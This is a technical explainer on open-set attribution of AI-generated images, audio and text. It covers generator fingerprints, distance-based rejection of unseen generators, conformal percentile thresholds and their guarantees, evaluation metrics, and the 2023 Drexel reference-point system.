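# Open-set source attribution for generated media: using anchor sets and percentile thresholds to reject unseen generators

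## Naming the generator of a file when the generator may be new

Source attribution is the task of identifying which generative model produced an image, recording, video or 3D object. It goes further than deepfake detection, which only sorts files into real and synthetic. A platform, licensor or investigator who has to act on a synthetic file often also needs to know which model generated it.

The source of a file is whatever produced it, usually a particular generative model, though some systems also count real-world capture by a camera or microphone. Suppose a platform holds sample images from four generators, A, B, C and D, and a user uploads an image made by a fifth, E, which appeared last week. A to D are known sources because the platform has examples of their output, and E is an unseen source. Closed-set attribution chooses only among the known sources, so it always gets this image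 wrong. Open-set attribution can also answer "unknown", which is correct here. The system does not have to name E, because it has no way to learn from its data that E exists.

Papers use the term "open-set attribution" slightly differently. *Proto-LeakNet* (Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato, 2026) presents naming and rejecting as two separate functions and avoids the term for rejection, because rejecting a file does not attribute it to a generator. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) follows the more common usage, in which an open-set method names known generators and flags or groups the rest.

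Generators like E are the normal case. One public collection of images, Community Forensics, covers 4,803 generators, many of them built on the Stable Diffusion model. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Fingerprints Run in the Family* that no list of known generators is complete. According to *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025), early attribution studies assumed that training had covered every generator in the test, and researchers later introduced open-set rejection because new models kept appearing.

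### Why generators leave traces

Attribution from the file alone works because generators leave unintended marks in their outputs, which researchers call fingerprints. These differ from watermarks, which a provider embeds deliberately. The nearest precedent is camera forensics, which identifies a device by its sensor's noise pattern. Researchers used the term "fingerprint" for years before *ManiFPT* (2024) proposed an explicit definition.

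The first explanations concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (Yu, Davis and Fritz, 2018) pointed out that a GAN's final weights depend on its training data, architecture, loss and settings, and even on the random numbers it starts from. Two GANs of equal quality therefore produce images in different ways. *Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of architecture. Operations such as convolution, upsampling and normalisation treat every region of an image alike, so their traces should be the same everywhere. A classifier trained on patches from a single position still recognised the architecture at every other position with more than 90 percent accuracy.

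Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have a peculiarity of their own. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in growing proportions, and the noisiest mixture is

$$x_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\varepsilon .$$

The first coefficient never reaches zero. Giusti and colleagues put it at about 0.07 for a typical Stable Diffusion schedule, so a faint copy of the image remains. But generation starts from pure noise, which the network was never trained on. They argue that this mismatch, called signal leak, leaves a residue specific to each model, mostly in broad features such as overall brightness.

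Livne and colleagues found the evidence in fine detail instead. Their classifier, trained on images from 25 generators, still worked after they filtered out coarse structure but failed when they filtered out fine detail. They then added the fine detail from one generator's image to a real photograph, a flat grey field or another generator's image. The stronger the addition, the more often the classifier attributed the result to the generator that supplied the detail. It still did so, though less reliably, when they shuffled the detail in 8-pixel blocks. This is the better evidence of the two about what a classifier uses, because the experimenters added the trace themselves. It does not rule out a coarse trace, which another encoder might pick up.

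A fingerprint reflects the whole process that produced an image, which complicates the notion of a "new" generator. Many image models work in a compressed representation, which a final component, the decoder, turns into pixels. When Chen and colleagues ran the compressed output of Stable Diffusion 1.5 through the decoder of version 2.1, their system attributed all 24 test sets, of 16 images each, to version 2.1. This effect is not general, since images from three newer families mostly kept their attribution after passing through another family's compression and decoding. Resolution alone can also change the attribution. When the larger model SDXL sampled at 512 pixels, the system attributed none of its sets to SDXL.

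Attribution also depends on a model's ancestry. Models that share weights, components or descent form a model family. The same study attributed light fine-tunes and merges to their base model in 551 of 576 sets, but in only 1 of 360 sets for fine-tunes toward a strong visual style. But Playground v2, which uses SDXL's architecture and was trained from scratch, was about as far from SDXL as from unrelated families. So if E is a light fine-tune of C, E's images may have practically the same fingerprint as C's.

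### From a file to an embedding

An encoder is a trained network that turns a file into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Livne and colleagues cut an image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and pass each through a small convolutional network. The layer just before the one that predicts the generator outputs 1,024 numbers, which can serve as the embedding. In *Anchoring the Unknown*, Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026) average the output of a pretrained audio network over the length of a speech recording, which also gives 1,024 numbers.

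The distance between two embeddings can indicate how similar their sources are only if the encoder responds more to the source than to the subject. An encoder for ordinary image search would place two pictures of a harbour close together no matter which generators made them. Chen and colleagues measured this difference between encoders by fine-tuning two base models on photographs and on anime. In features from a network trained to detect synthetic images, the base model accounted for 61 percent of the variation and the style for 24 percent. In features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the shares were 24 and 57 percent.

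### Nearest, and near enough

An ordinary classifier has one output per known source. The softmax function converts these outputs into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The probabilities for A, B, C and D add up to one, which leaves none for a new source such as E. If an image from E produces outputs of 1, 0, 4 and 0, the classifier gives C a probability of 92 percent. Outputs of −9, −10, −6 and −10 give the same 92 percent, because softmax depends only on the differences between outputs. The probability therefore measures only how well C fits compared with A, B and D, and it can be high even when C fits poorly.

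Open-set systems therefore make two decisions. Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of file $x$, let $r_k$ be a point that stands for known source $k$, and let $d$ be a distance. The first decision picks the nearest source:

$$\hat k(x)=\arg\min_k d\big(f(x),r_k\big).$$

The second compares a rejection score with a threshold $t$:

$$s(x)=\min_k d\big(f(x),r_k\big),\qquad \text{answer}=\begin{cases}\hat k(x) & \text{if } s(x)\le t\\ \text{"unknown"} & \text{if } s(x)>t.\end{cases}$$

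Suppose a system knows four sources, A, B, C and D, and receives an image from a new generator, E. The image lies at distances 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.4 from the four sources, so C is the nearest. If the system rejects any image whose nearest distance exceeds a threshold $t$, it correctly returns "unknown" with $t=0.5$ but wrongly returns "C" with $t=0.8$. Designers often set $t$ at a percentile of the scores (here, nearest distances) that files from known sources receive.

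The score can also be something other than a distance. Livne and colleagues use the margin of the classifier's top choice, and Neamtu and colleagues try two measures of uncertainty alongside distance. If the score measures confidence, the system rejects files that fall below the threshold rather than above it. The rule can also apply to several files at once. Chen and colleagues average the embeddings of a set of images that share a source and measure the squared distance from that average.

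Systems also differ in how they represent a known source. The most literal option is an anchor set, a small fixed collection of example files from each source. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) describes a database of this kind, in which the system finds the stored images most similar to the new one and gives it their label. Adding a generator requires only one or a few images, and an investigator can inspect the images that determined the label. However, the system must compare the new file with every stored file, and unusual examples can skew the result.

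A reference point replaces the examples with a single point, usually the average (centroid) of their embeddings. It takes little computation and is stable, but if a generator's files form two separate clumps, the average may fall in the empty space between them. A proxy is a reference point that the system learns together with the encoder during training, and it need not be the average of any files. Giusti and colleagues learn four proxies for each source, so the proxies can represent separate clumps. A new source has no proxy until someone trains one or uses an average instead.

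The word "anchor" can confuse readers of the original papers because it has several meanings. Chen and colleagues use "anchor sets" to mean the files they use to set the threshold, which are usually called a calibration set. In contrastive training, the anchor is the file being compared, and in proxy-based training it can be the proxy itself.

### Training the distances

Two training aims recur in these systems. The supervised contrastive loss works on a batch of labelled files, pulling files from the same source together and pushing the others away. Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution*, write it as

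$$\mathcal L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)} .$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of file $i$, $P(i)$ contains the other files in the batch from the same source, and $A(i)$ contains all the other files. The product $z_i\cdot z_p$ measures similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss favours the closest matches. For an image from generator A, the fraction is its similarity to another image from A as a share of its similarity to everything else in the batch, and training raises that share. A bigger batch supplies more files to push away, so the same researchers used batches of 6,000 images and accepted a lower image resolution to fit them into memory.

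A proxy-based loss compares each file's embedding with proxies, which are learned points, one per source, instead of with the embeddings of other files. Training pulls each embedding toward the proxy of its own source and pushes it away from the others, updating both the proxies and the encoder. Neamtu and colleagues use the Proxy-Anchor loss, which measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between an embedding and a proxy. With four sources, each file needs four comparisons, regardless of batch size.

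Because neither aim depends on a final layer with a fixed number of outputs, an encoder trained in either way can also place files from sources it never saw. The threshold rule depends on E's images falling in the gaps between known sources. Neither loss ensures this, because both arrange only the known sources and contain no term for E, so the result depends on how the encoder generalises.

### Rejection by distance before generated media

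The rule comes from open-set recognition, a branch of computer vision that deals with objects absent from a classifier's training data. Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem in 2013 as one of limiting "open space risk", the portion of space that a classifier labels as known although it lies far from any training data. In 2016, Bendale and Boult's OpenMax brought distance into deep networks by modelling each known class as a single cluster and adjusting the classifier's confidence according to an input's distance from the cluster's centre.

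Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, found a mismatch between training and testing in OpenMax and its successors. These methods measured distance at test time but trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss, which rewards a high softmax probability for the right class. Softmax ignores anything added equally to all outputs, so cross-entropy cannot guarantee tight clusters. When the researchers trained a network with cross-entropy on trains, buses and bicycles, the clusters were spread out, and images of bears and possums were hard to distinguish from the known classes.

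Their remedy was to train on distance as well. They gave each of the $N$ known classes a fixed centre on its own axis of an $N$-dimensional space, ten units from the origin. With $d_j$ the distance from an image to centre $j$, and $y$ its true class, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\,d_y-d_j}\Big)+\lambda\,d_y .$$

The first term falls as the right centre gets nearer relative to the others. On its own, it would share softmax's flaw of ignoring absolute distance, so distances of 3, 9, 9 and 9 would satisfy it as well as 13, 19, 19 and 19. The second term, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, penalises the absolute distance, which makes the total penalty lower in the first case. After training, the researchers moved each centre to the average of the training images that the network had classified correctly. At test time, they multiplied each distance by a factor that shrinks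 when one centre is clearly the closest, and rejected an image if its lowest product exceeded the threshold.

The gain was largest on TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, where the method scored 76.0 on AUROC, a measure of separation on which guessing scores 50. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 60.8. With only four known classes, the method scored 87.7 and a rival scored 92.8. Miller and colleagues suggest that four classes are too few for the network to learn features that reject unknown ones, and a platform with samples from only four generators might well have the same problem. Fixed centres also did slightly better than learned ones on most of the datasets, and held up better as the number of classes grew. This argues mildly against learned proxies, though the evidence comes from photographs of objects, whose appearance varies greatly within a class. Objects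 are also easier in one respect, because different classes of object don't share parts the way a new generator may share a decoder with an old one.

### Measuring success

Known-source acceptance is the share of files from known sources that the system does not reject. Known-source accuracy is the share that it both accepts and names correctly. A system that accepts 950 of 1,000 files from sources A to D and misnames 20 of those has an acceptance of 95 percent and an accuracy of 93 percent. Unknown-source recall is the share of files from unseen sources that the system rejects. With a higher distance threshold, the system accepts more files from both known and unseen sources, so acceptance rises and recall falls.

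AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random file from an unseen source gets a higher rejection score than a random file from a known one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) show that two systems can both score 1 even if one leaves a wide gap between the two groups of scores and the other leaves a gap so narrow that a tiny error in setting $t$ would misclassify files. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out that AUROC also does not measure whether files from known sources are named correctly. A system could separate known from unseen files perfectly and still confuse A with B every time.

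The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve covers both decisions. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (*Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, 2018) adapted it from face recognition. Each threshold yields one point on the curve. The point's height is the correct classification rate, or known-source accuracy. Its horizontal position is the share of unseen-source files that the system attributes to a known source, or one minus unknown-source recall. Miller and colleagues report three such points for a network trained on the ten classes of the CIFAR10 image collection and tested with unfamiliar images from a similar collection, CIFAR100. When the network accepted 10 percent of the unfamiliar images, it accepted and correctly named 73.8 percent of the known ones. That share fell to 63.8 percent when it accepted 5 percent of the unfamiliar images, and to 32.5 percent when it accepted 1 percent.

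At the far right of the curve, the system accepts every file, and the curve's height equals closed-set accuracy. The curve never rises above that height, so closed-set accuracy caps the area under it, as *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) notes. A system that correctly names the generator of 90 percent of files from known generators cannot exceed an area of 0.90, however well it rejects files from new ones. Papers often report only this area. *GHOST* (2025) objects that it combines results from all possible thresholds, while a working system uses only one.

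Many papers instead report a figure for a single threshold, the "FPR at 95% TPR" or FPR@95. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the system treats as positive, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it treats as positive. This figure depends on which files count as positive. The invented counts below describe one system, tested at two thresholds on 1,000 files from known sources and 200 from unseen ones.

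| Files counted as positive | Threshold $t$ | Known: accepted | Known: rejected | Unseen: accepted | Unseen: rejected | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.40 | 950 | 50 | 80 | 120 | 950/1,000 = 95% | 80/200 = 40% |
| Unseen | 0.30 | 880 | 120 | 10 | 190 | 190/200 = 95% | 120/1,000 = 12% |

Both rows can correctly be reported as "FPR at 95% TPR", depending on which class counts as positive. The 40 percent is the share of files from unseen generators that the system accepts when it keeps 95 percent of files from known generators. The 12 percent is the share of files from known generators that it rejects when it catches 95 percent of files from unseen ones. Someone comparing two papers could easily mistake the second figure for the result of a better system.

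The confusion is old. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts known data as positive, and others did the reverse. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) calls the two versions FPR95-ID (known files positive) and FPR95-OOD (unseen files positive), and criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found some papers that never state their choice. Source attribution papers also differ. Giusti and colleagues report the kind of figure in the first row, and Neamtu and colleagues report the kind in the second. The two conventions also require different data when the threshold has to be fixed in advance. The first requires only files from known sources. For the second, Neamtu and colleagues set aside ten speech generators to stand in for unseen ones,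 and their 95 percent applies to a new generator only to the extent that it resembles those ten.

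## What a percentile threshold does and does not guarantee

To set a threshold from known sources alone, a designer needs a calibration set of files that come from those sources but were not used in training. The procedure then has four steps.

1. Compute the rejection score of each of the $n$ calibration files, for example its distance to the nearest reference point.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, $s_{(1)}\le s_{(2)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$.
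3. Choose a rank $k$ and set the threshold to $t=s_{(k)}$.
4. Reject any new file whose score exceeds $t$.

For a target share $\gamma$ and $n$ held-back images, the threshold is usually the distance whose rank, counting from the smallest, is $(n+1)\gamma$ rounded up. Suppose the platform that knows generators A to D holds back 100 of their images and sets $\gamma$ to 0.95. Since $101\times0.95=95.95$, the threshold is the 96th smallest distance. If that distance is 0.62, the platform correctly rejects the image from E, whose nearest reference point was 0.7 away.

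A "95th percentile of distance" and a "5th percentile of confidence" accept exactly the same files if confidence is $-s$ or any other quantity that falls as distance grows. Switching from distance to confidence reverses the order of the files. Among 100 files, the one with the 96th smallest distance has the 5th smallest confidence, and the system rejects anything with a lower confidence than that file.

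Raising $t$ adds files to the accepted group and removes none, so moving from 95 to 99 percent acceptance never improves recall on unseen generators. Improving both acceptance and recall requires a better score, which in practice usually means a better encoder.

### Where the 95 percent comes from

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assumes that the calibration files and a new file from a known source are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probability of any outcome. Assume also that no two scores tie. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks among all the scores. The system accepts the file when its rank is $k$ or lower, so

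$$\Pr(\text{accept})=\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With $n=100$ and $k=96$, this gives $96/101$, or 95.05 percent. Setting the threshold at the 95th score would give only 94.1 percent. The argument does not depend on the encoder or the shape of the clusters.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn the same idea into a statistical test. For a distance, their p-value becomes

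$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where the count covers the calibration files that lie at least as far out as $x$. With 100 calibration files, rejecting when $p\le0.05$ is the same as cutting at the 96th distance. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the file has a 97 percent chance of coming from a new generator. That chance also depends on how common new generators are and where their files fall.

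The 95.05 percent is an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a platform draws one set and keeps the resulting threshold. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, study how far that one threshold can stray. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of scores from known sources, so that the platform's true acceptance is $F(s_{(k)})$. If the calibration files are independent draws from this distribution, each $F(s_i)$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The true acceptance is then the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers, and it follows a known law:

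$$F(s_{(k)})\sim\text{Beta}(k,\,n+1-k),\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}.$$

The table applies this law to a 95 percent target.

| Calibration files $n$ | Rank $k$ | Average acceptance | Standard deviation | Chance that true acceptance is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 95.0% | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 100 | 96 | 95.0% | 2.1 points | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 95.0% | 0.7 points | under 0.001% |

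With 100 files, only four lie beyond the threshold, so a few unusual images can move it. The spread shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many files. More extreme percentiles need even more data. Bates and colleagues note that a threshold meant to reject 1 percent of known files may well reject more than 1.5 percent, even with 1,600 calibration files.

A designer may want 95 percent to be a minimum rather than an average. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a condition, based on the binomial distribution, for choosing a higher rank. Under this condition, setting the threshold at rank 960 of 1,000, or 99 of 100, keeps true acceptance at or above 95 percent in at least nine calibrations out of ten. The higher threshold can also let in more files from unseen sources.

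The 95 percent is the share of files from known generators that the system accepts, including those it attributes to the wrong generator. It does not determine the share of accepted files that come from unseen generators, or the share of "unknown" answers that are wrong. Suppose users upload 10,000 images from known generators and 100 from new ones. The system rejects about 500 of the known images, so even if it also rejects all 100 new ones, five out of six "unknown" answers are wrong.

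The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure addresses the false alarms by sorting the p-values of a whole batch and choosing a cut-off that limits the expected share of known files among the rejected ones. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds even though all the p-values depend on one calibration set, though again only on average over such sets. The procedure may meet the limit by rejecting very few files, so it does not guarantee that the system catches files from unseen generators.

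### Calibration files that resemble new files

Exchangeability is easy to lose in practice, most often because the threshold is calibrated on training files. Training has already pulled these files' embeddings towards the right reference points, so their distances are typically too short, which makes the threshold too strict for new files. To avoid this, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) fits the scoring rule on one part of the data and applies it, unchanged, to a separate calibration part and to new files. Files used to compute a centroid also belong in the training part.

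The calibration scores and the new images' scores must also come from the same formula. Suppose a designer measures each calibration image's distance to its true source, but the system measures a new image's distance to the nearest source. The true source is never closer than the nearest one, so the calibration distances are too large whenever the two sources differ. The system will then accept more than 95 percent of images from known sources, and possibly more images from unseen generators.

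Calibration files need the same processing as new files, including compression, resizing and re-recording. If users upload compressed images but the platform calibrates on originals, the threshold is set for the originals. Ramos and colleagues consider a simple case in which scores follow a bell curve folded at zero. If new scores spread 10 percent wider than calibration scores, the share of files accepted falls about three percentage points below a 90 percent target. Adding more calibration files with the same mismatch does not correct this shortfall.

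A simulation with radio transmitters shows a larger loss. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope*, identify devices by their hardware imperfections and set each device's threshold at the 95th percentile of its distances. When they moved four known devices to a radio channel outside the training range, the system rejected 940 of 8,000 genuine signals, about 12 percent instead of the expected 5. The rate was 13.6 percent for one device and 5.65 percent for another. Two conditions for the 5 percent rate failed at once, because the channel had changed and the thresholds came from training signals. But with a channel inside the training range, the system wrongly rejected only 3.9 percent on average, which suggests that the change of channel was the main cause.

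Changed processing can also lead a system to name the wrong source, so a platform cannot assume that altered files will be labeled "unknown". Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested a conformal system on text from seven language models, with human writing as an eighth source. The system listed every source that remained plausible at a nominal error rate of 5 percent. Armstrong counted a list of exactly one source as an attribution and any other list as a rejection. The system gave a single wrong source in 0.27 percent of cases after another model paraphrased the passages, but in 40.8 percent after a rewrite in the style of human financial filings. For the worst-affected model, the rate after that rewrite was 85.7 percent.

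Calibration files can also be too similar to one another. Ramos and colleagues show that 1,000 frames from 20 videos, 50 from each, behave like 20 independent files if all the frames of a video have practically the same score. At rank 951, the standard deviation of acceptance is then 4.5 percentage points instead of 0.7, and the chance of true acceptance below 90 percent is about 12 percent. Real frames vary more than this, but several images from one prompt or several clips of one speaker raise the same problem. Not all published attribution systems meet these conditions. FakePCD, which works on 3D point clouds, is one that does not.

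### One threshold or one per source

The platform can pool the calibration files of A to D or set a threshold for each generator. A pooled threshold fixes only the average rejection rate across the pooled files. Suppose D's images scatter widely around their reference point, and the pooled threshold rejects 17 percent of them but only 1 percent of the images from each of A, B and C. With equal numbers of images, the average rejection rate is 5 percent. If D later supplies 70 percent of the uploads from known sources and the others 10 percent each, the rate rises to 12.2 percent, although no generator has changed.

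Differences of this size occur in real data. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) used one pooled threshold to decide which labels to list for each ImageNet photograph. They aimed to include the right label 90 percent of the time and achieved 89.8 percent overall, but 99.2 percent for photographs of flamingos and 50.8 percent for water jugs.

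Separate thresholds correct this imbalance but divide the calibration set. With 25 images per generator, the rule for 95 percent selects the largest of the 25 distances, so a single outlier sets the threshold. Acceptance then averages 96.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. With fewer than 19 images, the required rank exceeds the number of images, so the threshold becomes infinite and the system accepts every file it compares with that source. As a compromise, Ding and colleagues propose that classes with similar score distributions share a threshold, while classes with too few examples use the pooled threshold.

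With separate thresholds, the system may apply the wrong one, because it does not know which source a new file came from. An image from C that lies nearest to A will be tested against A's threshold. Vovk's result for separate classes covers an image tested against its own class, so it protects C's images if the system answers "unknown" only when an image fails the thresholds of all four generators. If the system tests only the nearest source, the designer can group the calibration images by the source the system assigns them. The 95 percent then applies to known-source images that the system labels as C, and images that C actually made may be rejected more often.

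### Why recall can be anything

All of these calculations use files from known sources. Suppose the platform gives C its own threshold and then encounters two new generators, G and H. G has a new architecture, and its images lie at least 1.2 from every reference point, well beyond every threshold, so the system rejects all of them. H is a light fine-tune of C, and its embeddings have the same distribution as C's, so the system rejects about 5 percent of H's images, the same share that it wrongly rejects from C. If H's images were less varied than C's and closer to C's reference point, recall on H could be zero.

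The calibration set, the thresholds and the 95 percent guarantee are identical in both cases. Recall depends on the distribution of scores from the unseen generator, which the procedure does not use. Cases like H occur in practice, since Livne and colleagues found rejection weakest for fine-tunes that inherit a known family's fingerprint.

A percentile threshold can work as calibrated and still fail to reject unseen generators. If the system ignored the file and drew a random number as its score, the threshold would still accept 95 percent of known files on average, but it would also accept 95 percent of files from any unseen source. Hennhöfer and colleagues note more generally that the proof of validity does not depend on the quality of the score, but that this quality determines how many anomalies the method can find.

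More known-source data does not remove the problem in general. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that when known and unseen data may overlap, no algorithm trained only on known classes can approach the best achievable error for every possible set of unseen classes, even as its training data grows. Without overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks can succeed in all cases only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The paper concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

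### What a bound on recall would need

One way forward is to assume that unseen data always lie more than some fixed distance from known data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection is then learnable, in a weaker sense. G satisfies this kind of assumption, but H does not. A platform would have to defend the assumption for generators that nobody has built yet.

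Another way is to collect files that include unseen sources, even without labels. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, combine a clean set of known files with a mixed set in which a share $\pi$ comes from unseen sources. Let $F_0$, $F_m$ and $F_u$ be the shares of known, mixed and unseen files with scores at or below $t$. Since the mixed set consists of the other two,

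$$F_m(t)=(1-\pi)F_0(t)+\pi F_u(t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad F_u(t)=\frac{F_m(t)-(1-\pi)F_0(t)}{\pi}.$$

Suppose 10 percent of uploads come from unseen generators, and the threshold accepts 95 percent of the clean set and 88 percent of the uploads. Then $F_u(t)=(0.88-0.9\times0.95)/0.1=0.25$, so recall is 75 percent. The platform can lower $t$ until the estimate reaches its target.

The method needs far more files when unseen files are rare, because dividing by a small $\pi$ magnifies every sampling error. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, a platform that wants 95 percent confidence and allows recall to miss its target by five points needs about 315,000 files in each set when $\pi$ is 10 percent, and about 35 million when $\pi$ is 1 percent. These sizes are sufficient but not strictly necessary, though in simulations with up to 10,000 files per set, recall often fell short of its target when unseen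 files were rare.

The platform also has to know $\pi$, or an upper limit for it if unseen files tend to score higher than known ones. Overestimating $\pi$ lowers the threshold and rejects more known files. The guarantee further requires future unseen files to follow the same distribution as those in the mixed set. This is hard to assume for generators, since a new release may produce files very different from those of earlier releases.

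*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces this requirement with the assumption that all files are exchangeable together with their labels. Past files can then be used to estimate how often new sources will appear. If 30 of 1,000 labelled files are the only ones from their source, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next file comes from a new source is 3 percent. The method lists likely sources for each file and, when needed, adds a "joker" that stands for all unseen sources. It guarantees that the list contains the right answer for, say, 90 percent of files. But if only 3 percent of files come from new sources, the system could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee. The exchangeability assumption also fails if labels arrive in order of release or if the collection has a fixed quota of files per generator.

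The most practical option is to hold back some known generators as stand-ins for unseen ones and measure recall on them, as Neamtu and colleagues did for speech. The result can depend heavily on which generators are held back. Armstrong left out each of the seven language models in turn and measured how well the scores separated that model's text from the other six models' text. AUROC averaged 0.93 and ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

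## One reference point per image generator: the Drexel system of 2023

Fang, Nguyen and Stamm of Drexel University built an early image system of this kind, holding back some generators for testing. Their system, described in *Open Set Synthetic Image Source Attribution* (2023), gave each known generator a single reference point and rejected images that lay too far from the nearest one. They released the paper in August and presented it at the British Machine Vision Conference in November.

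The Drexel researchers knew of no earlier open-set method for synthetic images, but two had appeared that year. *Progressive Open Space Expansion for Open-Set Model Attribution* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, March 2023) describes training small networks to alter the fingerprints of known images while preserving their content. The altered images stood in for unseen generators during training, and the trained system rejected any image whose highest softmax probability was too low. *A Siamese-based Verification System for Open-set Architecture Attribution of Synthetic Images* (Abady, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) presents a Siamese network, which passes two images through the same encoder and compares the results. The Drexel system is therefore an early open-set method but not the first, and its distinguishing feature is the distance rule.

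A "source" in the Drexel system is an architecture, not an individual trained model. StyleGAN2 is one source, whether it was trained on photographs of people, painted portraits or animals. Yang and colleagues defined sources more narrowly, counting a model as unseen even if it differed from a known one only in its random seed.

### From cameras to reference points

The encoder first learns to recognise 70 camera models from ordinary photographs. If it learned only from five generators, it might detect only the traces that separate those five and miss whatever distinguishes a sixth. Cameras, like generators, leave fine traces that don't depend on the scene, and 70 camera models give the encoder a wider range of traces to learn from.

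The same laboratory already had evidence that such features carry over to new sources. In *Forensic Similarity for Digital Images*, Mayer and Stamm (2019) trained a compact network, MISLnet, on camera models and used the 200 numbers in its last hidden layer as an embedding. A second network then compared the embeddings of two image patches and predicted whether they came from the same camera model. It was right 92.4 percent of the time even when neither camera had appeared in training.

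After this pretraining, Fang and colleagues discard the layer that names cameras and train the encoder on generators with a loss called ProxyNCA++. Teh, DeVries and Taylor (2020), in *ProxyNCA++*, developed it for image search among classes absent from training, such as new bird species or car models. Let $p_k$ be the learned proxy for source $k$, and $y$ the true source of image $x$. The loss is

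$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{-d(f(x),p_y)}}{\sum_k e^{-d(f(x),p_k)}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{\,d(f(x),p_y)-d(f(x),p_k)}\Big).$$

The right-hand form is the first term of Miller and colleagues' loss, with learned proxies in place of fixed centres. It omits their second term, which penalised absolute distance, so an image can have a low loss while lying far from every proxy. Teh and colleagues limit that distance by scaling every embedding and proxy to length one, so no two points can be more than 2 apart. Fang and colleagues write the loss without that scaling.

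The proxies serve only for training. Afterwards the system averages the embeddings of all $n_k$ training images from source $k$ to obtain its reference point,

$$r_k=\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}f(x_i),$$

and provisionally attributes a new image to the source $\hat k$ with the nearest reference point. It has to store only one point and one measure of spread per source, whereas an anchor set keeps examples.

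### Dividing by the spread

Some sources produce tighter clusters than others. The system measures the spread of each source and divides the distance by it:

$$\sigma_k=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\lVert f(x_i)-r_k\rVert^2},\qquad s(x)=\frac{d\big(f(x),r_{\hat k}\big)}{\sigma_{\hat k}}.$$

If $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $t$, which is the same for all sources, the answer is "unknown".

Suppose generator A has a spread of 0.2 and generator B a spread of 0.6. An image from B lies 0.9 from B's reference point, and an image from a new generator lies 0.5 from A's. Any threshold on plain distance that accepts the image from B also accepts the new one. Dividing each distance by the generator's spread gives scores of 1.5 for the image from B and 2.5 for the new one, so a threshold of 2 accepts the first and rejects the second.

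A shared threshold of 2 on the divided distance is equivalent to thresholds of 0.4 for A and 1.2 for B on the plain distance. These thresholds accept equal shares of A and B only if the divided distances of the two sources have the same distribution, and dividing by the spread doesn't ensure that. If A's embeddings follow a bell curve along a single direction, accepting 95 percent of them takes a threshold of 1.96. If B's embeddings vary equally along 200 directions, nearly all of them lie about one spread from the centre, and a threshold of 1.08 accepts 95 percent of them. With a threshold of 1.96 for both, the system would accept images almost twice as far from B's reference point as B's own images usually are.

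Fang and colleagues plotted the divided distances for their five known generators and found similar distributions. However, the plot uses training images and a different encoder from the one they finally chose. The spreads also come from training images, so new images from a known generator will tend to score higher, possibly by amounts that differ between generators.

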